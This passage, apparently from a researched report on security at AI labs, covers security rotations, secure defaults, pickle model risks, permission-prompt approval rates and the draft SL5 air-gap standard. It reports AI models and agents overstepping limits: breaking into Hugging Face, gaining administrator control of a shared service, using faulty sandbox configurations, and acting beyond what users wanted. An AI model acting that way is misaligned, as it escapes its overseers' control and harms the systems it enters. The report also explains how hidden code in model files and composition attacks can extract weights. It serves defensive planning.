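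In this effort, leaders also clearly chose security over speed, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from closer working and how much from extra people and a pause in new features. If all 150 engineers had stayed for three months, they would have supplied as much labour as 37 or 38 permanent staff in a year. A lab that hired that many permanent staff to work separately from its developers might have achieved some of the same things, though not by early summer.

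Exit criteria are better than a fixed end date in that a team has to stay until it meets them, but they also give engineers who miss their old jobs a reason to do as little as possible to meet them. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria or said who judged whether teams had met them, so outsiders can't tell how hard they were to satisfy. Someone from outside each team would need to check the result, ideally by attacking it.

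Evidence about outcomes is limited. After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used the company's own isolation tools, it found no case of a model breaking through to reach off-limits outside resources. It did find several faulty configurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic published no comparable search from before April, so the hardening's contribution is unknown. The effort also missed the contractors' tests, so moving many people into security did not ensure that anyone drew up a complete list of what needed protecting.

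### After the rotation ends

OpenAI made a similar move after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried in November 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. In August he reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, though only one of Reuters' two sources on the initiative gave that figure.

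Nobody has published how many engineers were involved, how long they were to stay, or what they built. Sottiaux's position could help, since an executive who controls product development can move its engineers and adjust their deadlines without asking another department. But the same executive would benefit from getting the engineers back early, and may also decide when the security work is finished.

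The gains from this kind of emergency work can wear off. Suppose a lab's rotation cuts the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights from 400 to 100. If new projects add 15 accounts a month and nobody removes any, the lab will be back at 400 in 20 months. Firewall exceptions accumulate in the same way, and teams may launch new services without the identity checks that were added to the old ones. Each control therefore needs a permanent owner before the people who built it go back to their teams. A lab that used a rotation because it had too few security staff may struggle to find one.

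Engineers returning from a security rotation could do part of the job. Someone who has spent three months removing unnecessary access knows how the controls work and why the lab wanted them, which is good preparation for becoming a champion. With a few protected hours a week, they could review their own team's new access requests and warn the security department when a control gets in the way. Without those hours, they will probably face three months of postponed product work and again put security off until after the next release.

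## Shared tools and secure defaults

A control built into the tools researchers already use takes less of their time than a champion's duties, and it keeps running when a release is due. Specialists still have to build and maintain it, but a few can do that for thousands of people.

A lab can build a written rule into its tools in several ways. It can provide a paved road, a supported set of tools that makes the secure way of working the easiest. It can set secure defaults in the tools researchers already have. Or it can remove the unsafe option, which engineers call making a system safe by construction. The table applies each method to a rule that model weights must stay in approved storage.

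| Form of the rule | What the lab provides | What a researcher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A page listing the approved servers | Copy the weights anywhere, knowingly or not |
| Paved road | One command that copies the weights to an approved server and starts the experiment there | Copy them elsewhere by hand, with more effort |
| Secure default | Training jobs that save to approved storage | Change the setting |
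| Safe by construction | Scratch servers that have no means of reading the weights | Ask the storage team to change the design |

### Google's safe types and Netflix's paved road

One of Google's examples is preventing SQL injection, an attack on databases. A program usually sends a database its commands as text. If a programmer pastes a visitor's input into that text, the visitor can type a command of their own and the database may run it. The traditional remedy was to teach programmers to handle outside text carefully. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) explains that Google changed the tools instead. The company's internal database functions accept only a special type of text, which programmers can assemble from words in the program itself or from trusted files. The tools provide no way to add arbitrary text, so trying to paste in a visitor's input causes an error before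 the program can run.

Google used the same method against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a website run hostile code in another visitor's browser. Kern writes that a large application such as Gmail once had tens of these flaws a year. By 2024, the combined figure for all applications built on Google's safer frameworks was in the low single digits. Some of the remaining flaws were in old components that Google had exempted. A small team of security engineers maintains the safe tools for many thousands of web developers, far more developers per engineer than embedding could support.

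Kern argues that training could not have done this. A big program may contain hundreds of places where a developer could make a mistake, and even one who fully understands the attack will eventually make one. If so, teaching model developers about attacks will help less than changing the software they use.

These figures come from Google itself, lack a comparison group, and concern accidental errors. Kern's method assumes that programmers who write and review code in pairs won't deliberately undermine it, so its success is weaker evidence about engineers who want to get around a control.

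Netflix's experience is better evidence of what developers will choose. Jason Chan, Netflix's head of security, described the aim as "guardrails instead of gates" in an interview published by Heavybit. A gate is a point where a project has to stop and talk to the security team. Netflix engineers quoted in Hasnain's *The Show Must Go On* wrote that the paved road could take a typical application from an empty project to a working internet service with logins in just under ten minutes. This saved developers days or even weeks, and many didn't care that the tools' original purpose was security. According to tl;dr sec's summary of a Netflix talk, the standard login library was also easier to debug and helped teams support their customers.

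However, the ten minutes were for applications "with no unusual security complications", and research at an AI lab often has unusual complications. None of these accounts measured break-ins.

### Three responses to hidden code in model files

Machine learning has its own version of the database problem. Researchers write most of their software in Python, whose built-in format for saving objects to files is called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python runs them when someone loads the file. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so a file that appears to contain a model can also contain code that steals passwords or deletes data.

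Files from insiders can also be dangerous. *BC-Breaking Change*, by a PyTorch developer who posts as mikaylagawarecki, is a notice to users of PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models. It cites an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who attacked large training runs by hiding code in model checkpoints.

Many people don't recognise the risk of loading a model file, so a lab's simplest response, telling researchers to be careful, may not be enough. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Respondents saw a script that opened a PyTorch file with no protection, and weren't told that the survey was about security. Only 28 mentioned that the file might run hostile code. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but most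 respondents specialised in machine learning or AI.

Those who do recognise the risk have trouble acting on it. Automatic scanners look for suspicious instructions, but *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that one scanner, PickleScan, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25%. When a popular language model set off such a warning, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, had to review its instructions by hand and then read the source code of the library that had produced it to establish that it was harmless. If this took two hours, a team that tried 15 new models a week would need 30 hours a week to check them all this way.

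Hugging Face responded in 2022 by offering another format, safetensors. A safetensors file holds a short description of the model's numerical weights, followed by the weights themselves, and contains no executable code. The format is also convenient for researchers, who can load individual weights without reading the whole file. By 2026 it was the default for distributing models on Hugging Face's platform, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

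Pickle files appear to be much less common in newer model repositories. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Repositories that had only pickle models received more than 400 million downloads a month. Qin and colleagues later studied 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3%.

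The rates of pickle use found by Kellas and colleagues (44.9%) and, about a year later, by Qin and colleagues (9.3%) are not directly comparable, because only the first study included old repositories and the two identified pickle files differently. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people who publish new models have mostly switched, while many older models have not changed. Even among the new models, Qin and colleagues found pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

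PyTorch chose a third response and changed its default way of opening pickle files. Since 2022 it had offered a restricted loader that permits only the few functions needed to rebuild a model's weights, but users had to turn it on. Version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, uses the restricted loader unless the user turns it off (PyTorch, 2025). The developers had been warning users about the change since version 2.4 because they knew it would break some existing programs.

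Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle models. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed something that the restricted loader blocks. The other 85% or so could use the restricted loader without anyone converting a file or learning what pickle does. For users of these repositories, the new default uses almost none of their compliance budget.

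### Why old models and overrides keep the risk alive

A secure default protects only people who have the new version and don't change the setting. Someone who still runs an older PyTorch gets the older default. Digregorio and colleagues found a similar delay with Keras, another machine learning library. After important security fixes were released in 2025, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones. People who convert a model to safetensors also often leave the pickle copy in the same repository for users whose programs expect it.

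In its notice, PyTorch told users to turn the restriction off if their files contained a complete model object, not only its numbers. For other blocked files, it told them to approve the specific functions each file needed, which is safer but takes longer. Some libraries turn the restriction off for their users, as Kellas and colleagues found in flair, a library for processing text. A researcher who loads a flair model with the library's usual command gets no protection and may never see the setting.

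A protective setting can also make people more confident than they should be. Digregorio and colleagues showed respondents two Keras scripts that differed only in whether "safe mode" was on. With it on, average comfort with loading the model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. Yet the researchers found ways to run hostile code with safe mode on, one of which simply used Keras's older file format. The Keras team then extended its protections to that format.

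The researchers also uploaded test attacks to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. None of the platform's scanners supported the file format that two of the attacks used, and the platform labelled both files "Safe".

Safetensors doesn't help when a model needs its author's own code. A researcher who invents a new architecture has to supply a program that describes how to use the weights, and anyone who wants to try the model must agree to run that program. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such code. They make up less than 2% of the models on the platform but probably include many of the newest designs. The number of new repositories with such code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, the month Meta and Alibaba both released new model families. None of the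 five platforms in the study fully isolated this code from the rest of the user's computer.

According to PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0*, the library's system for downloading models used to print only a warning before running code from an unfamiliar source, but has since started asking the user to confirm first. How much safer this is depends on how carefully people read the prompt.

### How carefully people approve requests

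Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, provide unusually good evidence on this question because they may ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

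Even a careful reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before it started work. They evidently read some of what they are asked to approve, perhaps because a plan appears less often and affects what they will get.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a model to judge each command blocked 89% of the same commands.

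The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than a lab's staff would be. Anthropic also sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automatic check the default. The check had done less well in an earlier test, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

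Sixty-two percent of users had avoided the requests, either by using a mode that skips them or by telling the agent not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the skipping mode. These figures are better evidence than the interviews about office workarounds because they come from records of what people did. But both options are official features, so using them breaks a rule only if the employer forbids it. At least one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the automatic check because the constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permissions entirely.

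Users may pay more attention to each permission request if they get fewer of them. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* described a sandbox, an isolated space in which the agent can use only certain folders and approved internet addresses. The agent asks the user for permission only when it needs something outside the sandbox. Anthropic found that this cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. An engineer who used to get 100 requests a day would get 16, well below the 50 after which the testers did worst. The company didn't publish how it measured the reduction, and a count of requests doesn't show whether the sandbox prevented any harm.

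The experiment suggests that when a lab requires a colleague's approval before anyone can use model weights, this adds little protection if the colleague approves requests all day, and much more if the lab has already removed the routine ones. OpenAI seems to apply the same reasoning to code reviews. Its co-founder Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company's models check code changes and help developers fix flaws before release, and that producing more findings for people to check is an "anti-goal".

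### Google's security keys

A central order produced one of the best-known successes in workplace security, which seems to contradict the critics. In early 2017 Google began requiring all its employees to log in with a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer. According to Krebs on Security's *Google* (2018), the company said nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on their work accounts since then.

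An attacker can use a fake website to trick someone into typing a password and a one-time code, then enter both on the real site. A security key works only with websites where its owner has registered it, so the attacker gets nothing usable from the fake one. Unlike the phishing training in San Diego, the keys didn't depend on anyone getting better at spotting fake emails.

A Google spokesperson said there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers", according to The Washington Times (2018). This does not rule out takeovers that nobody noticed. Google also didn't say how many accounts had been taken over before 2017, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Still, more than a year without a known takeover is impressive for a company that so many attackers want to breach.

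Google's employees apparently tolerated the order because following it took so little effort. CircleID's *Google Credits USB-Based Security Keys for Successfully Protecting Its 85000 Employees* (2018) describes the whole procedure as inserting the key and pressing a button, with no special software to install. The key also replaced one-time codes, which take longer to enter. An employee who disliked the key had no obvious workaround, since the account would not open without it.

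Convenience therefore seems to matter more than consultation, at least for a control like this one. Google may have tried the keys on some employees first, but it didn't need each team's advice, because accountants and researchers log in much the same way. A limit on data transfers is different because it may stop a researcher from saving a checkpoint without affecting an accountant at all. Consultation is then useful mainly for finding out how much the limit would disrupt people's work. Researchers will probably still look for a way around a rule that takes 72 minutes of their day, even if they helped write it.

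Kern's account fits this explanation. Google's security specialists designed the safe frameworks with the engineers who build frameworks, not with the thousands of developers who use them. The developers needed a tool that worked, and only a few people had to understand both security and software development well enough to make it.

Consultation might also help in itself, if people are more willing to follow a rule when they have been asked their opinion. A lab could test this by consulting half of its teams about a new tool, then giving every team the same finished version. If the consulted teams bypassed it less, the difference could not be due to the tool taking less effort to use.

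### Where shared tools fail

A shared tool has to keep up with the research it supports. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a loader that identifies which functions each machine learning library needs and blocks the rest. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. But it failed to load 36 of the 51 models from YOLO, a popular image recognition library. A team that depends on YOLO would have to turn PickleBall off or stop work until somebody fixed it, and the choice would probably depend on the team's deadlines.

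Sandboxes have the same weakness. Anthropic calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs wider network access breaks the isolation. If a lab releases a secure tool and then moves the people who built it to another project, researchers will probably stop using the tool within months.

Netflix planned for people who would leave the paved road. A member of its security team said in a talk published by InfoQ that some expert users needed very broad permissions, and that the company gave them separate cloud accounts. The speaker compared these accounts to a firebreak, because if an intruder took one over, the damage should stay inside it. A lab could do the same for researchers who need to run unfamiliar models by giving them machines with no access to the lab's own weights.

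Shared tools can make theft less likely, but they also concentrate risk. Suppose 50 teams each store a copy of the same weights in their own way, and each has an independent 10% chance of leaving a serious security hole in a given year. There is a 99.5% chance that at least one team leaves a hole, and one is enough for a thief to steal the weights. A single well-maintained storage system with a 2% chance of a serious hole is much safer against theft, but someone who breaks into it may be able to sabotage or shut down the work of all 50 teams at once. OpenAI's agents showed that this can happen when they gained administrator control of a shared service in July 2026.

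Kern accepts that some risk remains in the shared components, but argues that experts can examine a few stable components far more thoroughly than hundreds of applications. That is a good argument as long as somebody does examine them. Brockman writes that OpenAI is designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at the same time. For the storage system, this could mean that an intruder who got past the access rules would still face a limit on outgoing data, enforced by different software that a different team maintains.

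Overrides are harder to deal with because labs need them. During an emergency, an engineer may need to change a live system faster than the normal tools allow. Google permits this through what Kern calls a "break-glass" mechanism, which keeps a record for auditors. The record is useful only while overrides are rare, because nobody will investigate each case if a quarter of all sessions begin with one, as in Claude Code.

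A lab can make its overrides narrower. A researcher whose model fails to load could get permission for that one file, for a week, on a machine with no access to anything valuable. Turning off the restricted loader for the whole project should take more effort, because otherwise people will do that instead.

The lab can also count its overrides by searching its code for every place where somebody has turned the restricted loader off. Workarounds that happen outside its tools are much harder to count. If many overrides have the same cause, the security team can fix the tool instead of reminding people of the policy. In the 219 repositories that the restricted loader could not fully handle, Kellas and colleagues found only 36 different functions and classes that it didn't allow. A security team could review these once, permit the harmless ones for everybody and keep blocking the rest.

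## Building high-security research environments with researchers

Good tools can remove most of the inconvenience of an ordinary security control. This is harder with protection against the most capable states, because it partly means removing things that make research fast, such as an internet connection or the freedom to try new code on a model's weights. Good design can limit how much these restrictions slow research, but can't eliminate the slowdown.

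### What SL5 would change for researchers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is mainly intended for a lab close to fully automating AI research.

Work on the lab's most capable models would take place on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them, including the systems for training, running and studying the models.

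| Requirement | Effect on a researcher |
|---|---|
| No outside connection | No live web searches or package downloads, and outside data must pass screening before it comes in |
| Only tested and signed code in an enclave | No interactive coding beside the weights, so even a small change to a program needs testing first |
| A hardware limit on data leaving an enclave | Large results must shrink before they leave, or travel on encrypted disks |
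| Secure rooms for all equipment and terminals | No working from home, and no phones, cameras or video calls in the room |
| Five levels of staff vetting | A long background form and repeated checks, with interviews and travel notices at the higher levels |

Researchers would have more freedom outside the enclaves. On the rest of the isolated network, people and AI models could run experimental code that nobody had fully reviewed, provided it ran in a confined space with few privileges.

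Whether a limit on outgoing data is practical depends heavily on the details of the research. To take an invented example, suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the lab wants a thief to need two years to extract them. The limit would have to be about 32 kilobytes a second. If 1,000 AI agents each write 50 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, they produce 200 kilobytes a second, about six times the limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the models' intermediate reasoning before the output leaves. If that reasoning makes up 90% of the text, the remaining 20 kilobytes a second is within the limit. But safety researchers may need to read the reasoning, and they would have to do that work inside the enclave.

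Training across several sites is harder because each enclave must be in one facility and no network may link two enclaves directly. Thiergart and colleagues accept that these rules may make such training infeasible, and they speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical disks. Security staff can't tell whether a model would still learn well that way, so the people who design the training would have to find out.

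### Who wrote the draft, and for whom

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. By the March 2026 draft, its technical group had about 100 people, including security engineers from leading labs, government security specialists and datacentre operators. A second group of security leaders advised on strategy. The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, among others, but state that the people named don't necessarily endorse the draft.

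According to the draft, AI researchers also took part, but it identifies none of the 19 people it thanks as someone who trains models. The list was unfinished, so this is weak evidence about who took part. The technical group's five working parties covered machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, and none was specifically about how researchers work.

The first version concentrates on requirements that take years to meet. A chipmaker has to design security features into a chip before manufacturing begins, so a lab that asks for them when the chip goes on sale is too late. Secure buildings also take years. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Much of the early work, such as shielding server racks or encrypting the links between chips, should hardly affect researchers' daily work.

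Thiergart and colleagues say they want to preserve the speed of innovation, and they invite evidence that might change the requirements. But they don't estimate how much the requirements would slow research.

One rule in the draft suggests that it has not yet been tried on a working research group. Every terminal on the isolated network must be in a secure room, and only people with the highest of the five clearances, which is meant for custodians of the weights, may enter such a room without an escort. Taken literally, the rule means an ordinary researcher would need a custodian nearby to use a terminal. If one custodian could escort ten people, a lab with 300 researchers on the network would need 30 custodians who did little else. The lab could give everyone the top clearance, but that would make the clearance levels much less meaningful. The authors may intend something looser, and they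 expect to refine the draft considerably. A two-week trial in one office would probably expose the problem.

### Measuring work behind an air gap

The SL5 team plans to collect some of the missing evidence. It has advertised through MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, for people to help build a prototype SL5 datacentre with leading labs, and one of the listed projects is "air gap implementation & benchmarking researcher productivity". The team doesn't seem to have published any results, so outsiders can't tell whether an air gap would reduce researchers' output by 5% or by half.

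A simple benchmark would randomly assign similar tasks to researchers inside and outside the air gap and compare completion times. If the average task took ten hours inside and eight outside, the air gap would add 25% to the time. The trial should last for months, because people are slow in any new environment at first. It should also record which ideas researchers give up. If someone abandons an experiment because it needs an outside tool, the average will not include it, although losing it may hurt the lab's research more than a few slow experiments would.

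The benchmark should also include AI agents, since the draft expects them to do much of the research. An agent may need software documentation, new packages and other models, but it doesn't need a window or a phone signal. As agents take over more of the work, restrictions on data and code should matter more, and restrictions on people's offices less.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends testing guidelines for protecting model weights in a prototype at a government facility. That would let engineers make mistakes without disrupting a lab's main business. However, staff at a government facility may put up with measures that researchers racing to finish a model would not, so the labs would still need to run their own trials.

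Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to test research work under extreme controls. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that in April 2026 the company also met its goal of launching longer-term "moonshot" security research by choosing two projects and starting work on them. A goal of launching research is easy to meet, but Anthropic has since replaced it with more detailed goals for the two projects.

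### Cale's proposal: complaints first, rule later

Yonatan Cale's post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer) proposes preparing for an air gap long before it becomes compulsory. Some preparations take time but disturb nobody, such as laying extra network cables and leaving them unused. Others show what the air gap would break. With employees' consent, the lab could record which websites they use and look for a replacement for each, for instance by downloading a copy of Wikipedia. Cale suggests delegating many of these projects, because CISOs have little attention to spare but can often spend money.

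Controls that change how engineers work need a different approach. Cale's example is a more secure way of accessing model weights. The security team builds a rough first version, perhaps using pull requests, in which a programmer submits code for a colleague to review before it goes into use. Engineers try it, complain that it causes too much friction, and go back to accessing the weights however they like while the security team builds the next version.

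Suppose, as an invented example, that ten researchers who study a model's inner workings volunteer for the first round. Each makes 20 short runs a day, and each run needs a reviewer's approval, which takes half an hour. That adds up to ten hours of waiting in an eight-hour day, so the researchers give up within a week. The security team learns from their complaints that in 16 of the 20 runs, the researcher changes only a setting, such as which layer of the model to examine, and not the code.

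In the second round, a reviewer approves each program once, together with a list of settings that the researcher may change freely. Only four runs a day now need approval, and the waiting falls to two hours, so the researchers can work, although they still complain.

The second version also introduces a flaw. If a researcher can choose any layer and see its raw numbers, many harmless-looking runs could together copy the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. If the security team limited each run to ten megabytes of output, copying two terabytes would take 200,000 runs. A person making 20 runs a day would need 27 years, but an agent making 1,000 a day would need only 200 days. The third version therefore needs a limit on total output as well. Researchers' complaints alone would not have led to that limit, because researchers are unlikely to complain that a control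 is too easy to get around.

Now suppose the lab skips the trials, discovers an intruder, and orders all 200 researchers who use the weights to adopt the first version on Monday. They would need 4,000 approvals a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 83 full-time reviewers, compared with 17 for the second version. The lab doesn't have 83 spare reviewers, so it will probably approve code unread, exempt whole teams, or stop much of its research. Some researchers may also copy the weights elsewhere before the deadline.

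Cale's post is a proposal of a few hundred words, with no trial to support it. Anthropic planned something similar in 2024, when it promised researchers "user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights" as part of its ASL-3 preparations. It hasn't published how many versions the tools went through or what the researchers thought of them.

### The sceptics at Anthropic

Some people who have worked inside a lab doubt that any preparation would make such strict security tolerable. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote that he expected ASL-3 security to be close to familiar industry practice. He described ASL-4, which had to stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, as "a rough upper limit" on what the company could do without heavily interfering with its research and products. SL5 also covers the most sophisticated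 state attacks, so it goes beyond his limit.

Bowman was giving a personal estimate and warned that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few of his major points. He also thought the stricter precautions could take a long time to put in place, which is an argument for starting early.

Anthropic has since tested the easier half of Bowman's prediction. In February 2026, it reported that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It then removed the ASL-4 standard from its policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the company had never clearly defined that standard. RAND's SL4 now appears in the policy only as a recommendation for the whole industry. So Bowman's upper limit is still untested, and Anthropic no longer has a commitment that would require testing it.

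Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, was blunter in a personal post about the new version. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need protection from state-backed programmes within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He opposed Anthropic doing either unilaterally.

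Karnofsky also wrote that an impossible standard can produce compliance theatre, because people carrying out a safety measure they think is unreasonable may try hard to meet its letter and neglect its spirit. In his experience, targets worked best when they were ambitious but achievable. This fits well with Cale's proposal, since it takes fairly few resources to run a pilot and find out what is achievable. It also means that a lab should be willing to accept a pilot's finding that some part of SL5 isn't achievable.

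Rushing to reach SL5 would make it much more expensive, as the 83 reviewers suggest. By the time a lab needs SL5, it may earn more from its models' research than from selling access to them, so closing its network to customers would cost it less. But if models are speeding up research, each week of disruption would also delay more progress than it does today.

### Does taking part lower the cost?

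Involving researchers in the design of security controls can remove the extra work caused by bad design, but not the work needed for protection. In the hypothetical pilot, the researchers got back eight of their ten hours because they knew which runs were routine. But if researchers must not run untested code alongside the model weights, someone still has to test the code, even when researchers helped design the controls.

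Some apparent savings come from weaker security. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart argued that American security clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that dividing up information as governments do would make research prohibitively unproductive. She also doubted that engineers would move to the desert to live near a datacentre. The draft standard therefore allows secure offices in cities such as San Francisco and relies on private background checks. The offices may save a great deal at little risk if the encrypted links to the datacentre stay secure. The private checks are cheaper partly because they reveal less, and according to the draft they may not be enough.

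A pilot has to measure task time, researcher satisfaction and protection to separate these effects. If researchers are happier with the second version but their tasks take as long as before, consultation has made the delay more acceptable without reducing it. That could still be worthwhile if it leads to fewer workarounds. If tasks get faster but hired attackers also extract the weights faster, the lab has only traded security for speed.

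The easiest way around an air gap may be for the whole lab to decide that a model doesn't need one. Under the draft, the lab itself sets the thresholds at which a model needs SL5 protection. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that its models fell below the thresholds for stricter safeguards, though he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions. If researchers helped design a secure environment they could tolerate working in, they would have less reason to keep a model out of it.

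### Exposure while the pilot runs

Cale's version of a pilot protects very little while it lasts, because everyone goes back to the old way of accessing the weights between rounds. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 5%, and a clumsy control imposed today would cut it to 3%. Over two years of piloting, the chance of at least one theft is 9.8%, compared with 5.9% under the clumsy control. The pilot is therefore riskier, unless the clumsy control drives researchers to make so many stray copies that the yearly risk returns to 5%.

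This risk matters more if powerful models arrive before the defences are ready. The SL5 Task Force thinks labs will, on the present course, probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Its plan to switch on SL5 within six months also assumes that somebody will recognise the right moment at least six months ahead.

Pilots also take security staff away from other work. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic had focused so much on protecting weights, especially by limiting outgoing data, that it had neglected "unsexy" improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. A lab that put its best engineers on an air gap for 2029 could neglect such improvements. Delegating the work, as Cale suggests, would help only if the lab could find capable outsiders and trust them with details of its defences.

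While a lab is still experimenting, it can introduce the controls that hardly affect researchers and cut the number of people with standing access to the weights. It can also close the old route one team at a time, as soon as the new one works for that team. This would protect some of the weights' users years before the last complaint is settled. The lab should set the final date before the pilot begins, and someone outside the security and research teams should approve any extension, because both teams can usually think of one more improvement.
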